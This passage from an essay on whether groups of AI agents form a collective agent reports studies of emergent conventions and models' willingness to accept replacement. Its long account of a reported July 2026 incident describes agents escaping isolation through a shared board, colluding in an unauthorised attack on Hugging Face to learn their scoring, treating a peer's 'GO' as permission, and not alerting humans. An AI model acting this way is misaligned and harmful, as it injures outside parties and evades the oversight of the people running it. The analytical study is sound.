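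Pooled across all groups, the results showed synergy with each prompt. The first test was whether a group's total error predicts its own future better than the members' guesses do. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed it at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent, so the evidence from this test comes entirely from the pooling. On a second test, for synergy between pairs of agents, 37 per cent of groups passed with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas, and only 18 per cent with the instruction to think about others.

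That instruction did clearly affect a third measure. Riedl calculated how well the guesses of any three agents jointly predicted the group's next error. With the first two prompts, they predicted it no better than in the shuffled data, but with the third prompt they predicted it clearly better (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently when they also had the instruction. He concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

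The integration is modest. Three agents together predicted the group's next error no better than the best two of them, and Riedl describes these groups' state as stable but redundant. These groups also didn't win significantly more often than the others. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination did. This makes sense because the game requires players to aim at the same total while making different guesses.

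Four other models gave broadly similar results, with exceptions. Groups of agents running on the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, won at most 14 per cent of their games. Agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes repeated the same reasoning without making progress. When told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, they reread the instructions looking for an integer in between and overlooked the possibility that the other players had changed their guesses.

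A system can have synergy without being an agent. The two coins and the lamp have as much synergy as two coins can have, but no goal. Synergy doesn't require thought either, since Riedl notes that such structure also arises in simple systems, including models of contagion. He says it shouldn't be taken as a sign of consciousness. His strongest result is evidence that the members' behaviour fits together in a way that matters to the task. A group mind would need this kind of coordination, but a good relay team also has it.

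### Conventions that no agent chose

Groups of language models can also settle on a common practice without anyone proposing it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 instances play a naming game in randomly assigned pairs. Each instance picked one of ten letters, gaining points if its partner picked the same one and losing points otherwise. Each could see the results of its last five turns, but its prompt didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

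Some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no preference among them. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents respond to mixed experiences. In one game with only the letters M and Q, an agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85 per cent of the time. After the same two failures in the opposite order, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. If the agent had no bias, the two percentages would be equal.

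In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that such conventions are spontaneous. They argue that a rule in the experiment's code makes a successful letter more likely to succeed again. They also suspect that the models recognise the game from research papers in their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

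Ashery and colleagues say that each agent in their experiment saw the full list of letters at every turn and had no instruction on how to use its memory. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that contamination is a real concern for some experiments, but says the interactions also produced the collective bias. This is a good answer about the bias, because an agent that knew populations converge still wouldn't know which letter they would converge on. It is less convincing about convergence itself, which may well have been described in the models' training data.

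In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the bias changes with the number of agents, using 11 pairs of words and four models. Running thousands of instances would have been too expensive, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five turns. They checked that simulations using these probabilities closely matched results from the models themselves, then simulated populations this way.

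Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed one. For example, Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his", though their individual preferences were nearly identical.

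Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the proportion of populations that settled on "African" rose from 60 per cent with three agents to 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and practically all with 1,000. In a small group, a few lucky matches can decide the outcome. In a large group, luck averages out and the agents' slight tendencies decide it. Flint and colleagues describe very large populations with the equation

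dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting one with memory j. The first term on the right represents agents leaving memory k, and the second represents those arriving. The population as a whole changes without randomness, so its starting point determines where it ends up.

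They call these outcomes "collective misalignment", meaning a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the population does, not a conflict with human values. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Testing one agent, or even a group of ten, could therefore mislead someone about a population of thousands.

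This is a real group-level effect, but it doesn't make the population an agent. A goal of agreement would predict most of the results, but not that large Llama populations never settled between "old" and "young". The equation, which contains only the agents' individual tendencies and random meetings, correctly predicts that failure. The population also has no means of noticing that it has adopted a word most of its members initially disliked, and none of its members is trying to steer it.

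### Does a good prediction find an agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues treat agency as a matter of predictive success, much as Dennett did with the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he considered a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The stance correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but he dismissed the example because people could already predict this without mentioning beliefs. The same objection applies to giving a parked van a constant goal.

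Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They might foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order. But unless they saw him as wanting to buy shares, they wouldn't realise that he could have placed the same order by other movements, with the same effect on the market. Dennett thought they would miss a real pattern.

Critics can reply that a pattern needn't be an agent. Weather forecasters rightly predict a storm's path by treating it as a single thing, but the storm doesn't want to reach the coast. Dennett could answer that the forecasters don't rely on the storm having goals. He would be right, so a successful prediction is evidence of agency only if making it required attributing a goal. The naming-game populations do badly by this standard, but a country under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting does well because its supposed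 preferences predict how it will respond to other countries' pollution.

Whether such a country really is an agent, or only behaves like one, depends on whether agency is more than a way of behaving. Someone who thinks an agent must have experiences, or must be organised to check its own judgments for consistency, will say that treating the simulated country as an agent is at most a convenient model. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that agency is only goal-directed behaviour. A functionalist may be satisfied with less, but will still want to know how widely the predictions hold. If they hold only for taxes and fail when someone bribes the officials who count the votes, the supposed goal explains less than it seemed to.

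*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. Agents are supposed to have a boundary separating them from their surroundings, actions that originate in them, goals, and the ability to adapt. On the paper's account, whether a system has any of these depends on choices made by whoever describes it. The robot vacuum shows how this could work. If the boundary encloses both actor and critic, and people intervene only by moving dust, there is one agent that wants dust. If people can also tamper with the critic, they need a model with two parts, neither of which wants dust.

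Agency can depend on the frame of description without being a matter of opinion. People can choose which interventions to consider, but whether the one-agent model then predicts the results isn't up to them. Similarly, a seated train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and both are facts. Frame-dependence applies just as much to a single person, whom a surgeon and a creditor describe in different ways, so it gives no special reason to doubt group agents.

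Two people can disagree about whether the washing-machine company is one agent without either being wrong. A customer who can only write letters may predict every reply by treating the company as one agent that wants to protect its reputation. An auditor who can question the directors separately, and see what happens when one of them resigns, may find that the replies depend on a single manager's fear of losing her job. The auditor can test the company in more ways, so she has better evidence about whether it would keep its promises after that manager left.

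## Whether a group of AI agents can be one agent

An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by running commands or sending messages. The members of a group of AI agents may be copies of one model, and one member can give another an exact duplicate of its records. A researcher who studies such a group therefore can't assume that each member has a different past and a mind that nobody can copy, as an auditor can when questioning a company's directors separately. There is also no settled view of what counts as one member.

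### Why copies are not yet one agent

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. A company can load the same weights onto thousands of machines, and each running instance has its own context, the text it has received and produced so far.

Suppose the washing-machine company replaces its telephone staff with two instances of one model. If a customer asks both the same question, they will usually give similar answers, as two calculators of the same make do without any contact between them. But if she tells the first instance her order number, the second doesn't have it, and if the first promises her a pump by Friday, nothing leads the second to keep the promise.

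The instances would come closer to being one agent if they shared a file of promises, read it before answering and corrected any entries that conflicted. This would work even if they ran on different models. The sailors who fixed their ship's position were connected in this way, although the plotter and the man at the alidade were different people doing different jobs.

Sameness can even weaken the case for a group agent. List and Pettit's best argument depends on the judges disagreeing, which lets the court hold a view that most or all of them reject. If the judges are three copies of a model that read the same papers and agree on every question, the majority's views are as consistent as each copy's, but the court has no view of its own. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from one is worth less than it seems. In Riedl's guessing game, players who all reasoned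 alike could overshoot the target together. Copies can still disagree if they see different papers, as agents working on different tasks do.

Exact copying gives AI agents one advantage over people. When a company's head of service retires, her successor gets her files but not her memory of writing them. Engineers can copy an AI instance's whole context to a second machine, where a new instance starts with all the information the first one had. The two diverge as soon as they receive different messages. Whether they were one agent in two places before then depends on what an AI agent is.

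### Where one AI agent ends

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, consider five things a model might mean by "I": its weights, the running instance, its family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. If engineers delete every copy of the weights, the self that consists of the weights is gone. The family has lost one member, and the goal survives if another system pursues it.

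They trained five openly available models on each of these self-conceptions, using 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues for each. The dialogues stated what "I" refers to and when it ends, and contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments. They then told each model that an identical deployment was running elsewhere and asked the model whether it considered that deployment to be itself. They also asked whether it would approve of a plan to shut it down and give its work either to the identical deployment or to an unrelated one that could do the work equally well.

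| What the model learned to call "I" | Calls the copy itself | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Without the added training, the models almost never said the copy was them. Their answers about the copy after training aren't very surprising, because the dialogues more or less contained those answers. Their answers about replacement are more interesting, because none of the dialogues included the idea that a model should mind being replaced. But the models were choosing in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so the results may not predict what a model would do if someone really tried to replace it.

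An instance that regards its copy as itself may have less reason to protect its own run, which could make cooperation easier. But this doesn't by itself make the two one agent. A model that identifies with its goal would have to count every system with that goal as itself, including systems it will never communicate with.

Another possible boundary is the persona, the character that a model plays. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes putting a model into a range of personas and asking which pieces of writing each would claim. The same weights can produce many personas, so counting personas gives a different number of agents than counting sets of weights.

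These boundaries may also change. *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Raymond Douglas and colleagues, found that models can identify with their weights, instance, persona or family, and that the choice is unstable, according to the blog post *When Models Identify as a Swarm*. The post adds that a model may change how it identifies after talking to a user who has a particular theory of AI identity, even if the conversation is about something else. If so, agents that talk to one another might also change how they identify.

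Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that List applies the same conditions for agency to people, organisations and machines. List thinks that biological, social or electronic "hardware" can support agency. An observer can therefore draw an agent's boundary wherever the conditions hold, regardless of what a model calls itself. The boundary may enclose one instance, a team of instances or a whole population.

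Fourie contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Manuel Velasquez that people have real intentions because they have conscious minds, while a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Velasquez can still say that a corporation's members are real agents. But if the members are AI systems without conscious minds, their intentions are presumably "as-if" too, and he would have to look for the real agents among the people who built or launched them. Moen's objection that a group mind would be an extra mind has a similar problem, because someone who denies that an instance has a mind can't raise that objection against a group of instances.

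### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. One agent with an impossible exercise found a place where other agents could read what it wrote and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

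*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score their exercises. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

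The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. There were far too many to read, so they left most of the analysis to other instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. These instances made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that this may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. OpenAI also redacted some details and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the thoughts in the report are paraphrases. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from some exceptions they point out. The evidence for the size of the board is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular agent's reasons for using it.

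Nobody appointed a leader, but an agent that arrived about ten hours after the board began became the main coordinator of the early projects. It had the same exercise as the founder and a much larger budget for working on it, and the founder sent it a file of notes. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack. Agents that received assignments often passed on parts of them. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator.

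The newcomer and the founder had the same exercise and probably the same weights, but the newcomer called the founder its predecessor and chose a name to tell the two apart. Other agents called those with the same exercise "exact duplicates" and teamed up with them. They seem to have regarded a duplicate as a useful colleague rather than as themselves, much like the models in Hao and Ho's experiment before the added training.

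### Holds, vetoes and quarrels

To avoid spoiling one another's work, the agents began to label messages with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and to name an "owner" for a shared task or file. On one team, only the owner was supposed to write to a certain shared file. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate with a backup hesitated, because restoring the file would break the rule. The teammate found that another agent had waited for a while before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown during which anyone could object. Nobody did, and it restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and left the restored file as it was.

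The same conventions could also have little effect. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had changed shared work despite its HOLD, and wrote that whoever did it must be reckless or malign. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have obeyed a signed message without checking the signature.

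Some conventions caught on slowly. One agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none ever did. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently, and its teammates eventually used its mailbox. Other agents then copied it. An agent new to mailboxes could treat them as established practice, as the repair shop's new recruits treated the notebook.

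Agents also took risks for one another. Coordinators looked for volunteers to run experiments that could ruin the volunteers' chances of passing but might produce information for the rest. One agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, saying the result would save "hundreds". The reluctant agent had earlier written in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." It appears to have gone through with the experiment, but the investigators couldn't confirm this.

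Other agents put their own task first or refused on principle. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own experiment shortly before finishing, because the risk to its exercise seemed to outweigh the benefit. At least one agent recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. When an agent asked the board whether it might email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as improper, and the first agent dropped it. Such refusals were rare. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

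### A status that rested on a mistake

The agents had read a research paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scoring system would read their transcripts. They thought it would disqualify any agent that had seen its answer illegitimately, even if that agent later found a legitimate route to it. They called such agents "poisoned". As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI ran no such check.

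The founder messaged the later coordinator about the strict scoring and everything else the board had learned. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own exercises. Recruiters told poisoned agents that they should take part in dangerous experiments because they had nothing left to lose. One agent with a very large budget left worried about giving up its chance to pass, but concluded that the chance was probably close to zero anyway and that the sacrifice was rational.

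Searle's formula fits only part of this. On the board, having seen the answer (X) counted as being poisoned (Y). As a claim about the scoring, that was false, and the agents' agreement could not make it true. But "poisoned" also marked a position on the board, because it affected who got warnings and who came under pressure to take risks. That position was real as long as the agents treated one another accordingly. Similarly, a healthy man really is an outcast if villagers avoid him because they wrongly think he has failed a medical test.

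Unlike the rumour about the savings bank, which was self-fulfilling, the belief about the scoring stayed false. The belief still guided the work of hundreds of agents, including the search for clues that led them to Hugging Face. Someone who listed every character the agents sent, without knowing what "poisoned" meant to them, couldn't explain why a recruiter approached one agent and not another. Any other word would have worked as well if the agents had used it the same way.

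An AI-assisted post in the newsletter Contraptions describes a similar case involving permission, taken from OpenAI's own account. One agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and proceeded. Neither had any authority over Hugging Face's computers, but among the agents using the board, a GO from a peer apparently counted as permission.

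### How much unity the board had

By List and Pettit's standard, the board was a poor candidate for agency. It stored information that guided action, and many of its members shared the aim of getting impossible exercises to pass. Members could also correct mistakes, as when one agent wrongly predicted the timing of the next wave of technical interruptions and others soon pointed out the error. But no procedure combined their judgments into one view. One agent was able to veto a polite email while most of the active members were joining an attack on a company. People can be that inconsistent too, but others can challenge them about it. The board had no spokesperson who could answer for everyone, so an outsider couldn't have made an agreement with it.

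The team with the shared file was a better candidate for being one agent because it had a rule about who could act, a way to object and some respect for precedent. But a few tasks over a few days are little evidence that it would have kept its commitments consistent for long.

Bratman's account fits that team at least as well, and doesn't require a group agent. The instances used HOLD and VETO, which everyone could see on the board, to make their separate plans fit together. If instances have plans at all, they seem to have shared some. The demand that the reluctant volunteer keep its word seems to fit Gilbert's joint commitment better, since it implies that the volunteer couldn't simply change its mind. Searle would object to both descriptions, because he denied that running a program is enough for having intentions, individual or shared.

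The board gives Moen some support. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
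| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the collective | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, most agents joined for reasons connected with their own exercises, and the members' motives largely explain the attack. But they don't explain how the agents organised the work. An agent that wanted to know about the scoring still had to find out which jobs other agents had taken, and it did so by reading the board.

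The case for cognitive unity is stronger. Notes outlasted the agents that wrote them, discoveries reached agents with different exercises, and members divided the work into what they called "lanes". Wijk and colleagues think the board reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. They say they don't know how difficult some of these were, or how much of the coordination was a distraction. Rupert could reply that individual agents did all the thinking. The investigators' software traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. This is a far more detailed record than anyone has of a ship's crew, and it would make his reply easier to test.

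A test like the one that Jørgensen and colleagues propose would require rerunning the whole episode with something changed. Researchers could, for instance, prove to one agent that nobody would check its transcript. If the board worked as a single goal-seeker, the news would reach every agent it concerned and the projects based on the mistake would stop. If the board were a loose crowd, the news might change the plans of only that agent and a few neighbours. The way the attack actually ended doesn't show which description is right. Activity fell sharply after the main coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, but so many other agents stopped at the same moment that nobody can tell how much of the fall came from losing leadership and how much from losing labour.

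None of this is evidence that the board had experiences. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board, but a model trained on human writing could produce those words without being excited. *Contraptions* reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth criticised commentators for attributing feelings to the agents. Even if each instance felt something, List's argument that companies are too loosely integrated to have much experience would also apply to the board, which connected the instances mainly through files and short written messages.

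### Why the agents helped one another

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that the agents came to see themselves as members of a collective. Some of them used the word "swarm", and the post proposes that this language spread from agent to agent and made them more willing to defer, imitate one another and put the group first. It relies on short excerpts from an OpenAI presentation, and acknowledges that other excerpts contain the terms "peers" or "other agents". It also suggests tests, such as checking whether the language grew more collective over time and whether the agents who used it deferred more.

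The agents' use of "we" is weak evidence for this explanation. The agent with the large budget wrote that a sacrifice would help the team but "forfeits our chance", using "our" to mean only itself. Ludwig argued that even among people, plural pronouns don't prove that group agents exist.

A reader of the post suggested another explanation in the comments, that the agents helped others because they expected help in return. The agents did sometimes bargain. For example, one offered to run a program that might help another with its exercise if the other would do the same, and the other agreed. But explicit trades made up a very small part of the board's activity, and agents that were about to stop running also gave help that nobody could return. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to free-ride. A general habit of helping, learned in settings where it usually benefited the helper, would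 fit this evidence better than individual bargains. The sacrifices were also smaller than they sound, since many of the volunteers believed that they had already failed.

Training could have produced such a habit. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigators didn't look into this. Having the same weights may also have helped the agents coordinate. They often seemed to understand messages so terse that a person would need a page of explanation, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because similar models were working on similar tasks. Such similarity can make coordination easier, but it doesn't make the agents a single agent.

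The post in *Contraptions* suggests that the agents' words, such as "peer" and "sacrifice", may only have been convenient labels for sharing out work. It compares the agents to a robot in Isaac Asimov's story *Reason*, which runs a power station perfectly while believing that it serves a god. A false story can guide competent action, so the agents' success doesn't show that they described themselves accurately. The post also reports the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf's argument that talk of rogue agents hides an ordinary failure to secure the environment in which OpenAI ran them. That failure may well explain how the attack was possible, but not why the agents divided up the work and kept to one another's holds.

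The post proposes an experiment in which researchers change what an agent writes to itself while keeping everything else about the same. If replacing its talk of helping the collective with "working on it" changed what the agent did next, the talk was part of the cause. If not, the talk probably had little effect. Until someone tries this, common training and a shared mistake about the scoring seem to explain more than a swarm identity does. Both would lead agents to cooperate whether they thought of the others as themselves, as colleagues or as useful strangers.

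### Groups that include people

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that a group of people and AI agents can be a collective agent without any shared consciousness. Its members must have aligned goals and complementary abilities, and they must interact in a stable way. For example, a doctor who understands a patient's circumstances and an AI system that finds patterns in thousands of scans may together reach a better diagnosis than either could alone.

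One objection is that these conditions would turn every useful tool into part of an agent. The paper replies that some contributions are part of a group's thinking, while others only serve it. This distinction needs a test, and one possible test is whether the people and the system correct each other over time. If the washing-machine company's engineers check a program's warnings about pumps, report its mistakes and change their orders in response, there is a stronger case for counting the program as part of the company's thinking than for counting a pocket calculator.

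The paper's condition about goals seems too strict, because it requires human values to be deeply integrated with the AI system's objectives. A company with a disloyal finance director may still be an agent, so a company with a badly aligned program might be one too. It matters more whether the rest of the organisation can notice the conflict and act on it.

OpenAI's staff and its agents did badly by that standard in July. The staff set the exercises, but the agents spent days on a project that nobody had assigned. The investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

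The law may not need to decide whether the message board was an agent. Fourie separates legal from moral agency, and observes that the harmful actions in recent incidents of this kind have not been attributed to any particular agent, whether a company or its developers. Dewey pointed out that a court could in principle treat almost anything as a legal person. But the board had no money to pay a fine, and OpenAI says it deactivated the model that most of the attackers ran on. OpenAI, however, can pay compensation and change how it runs its tests.
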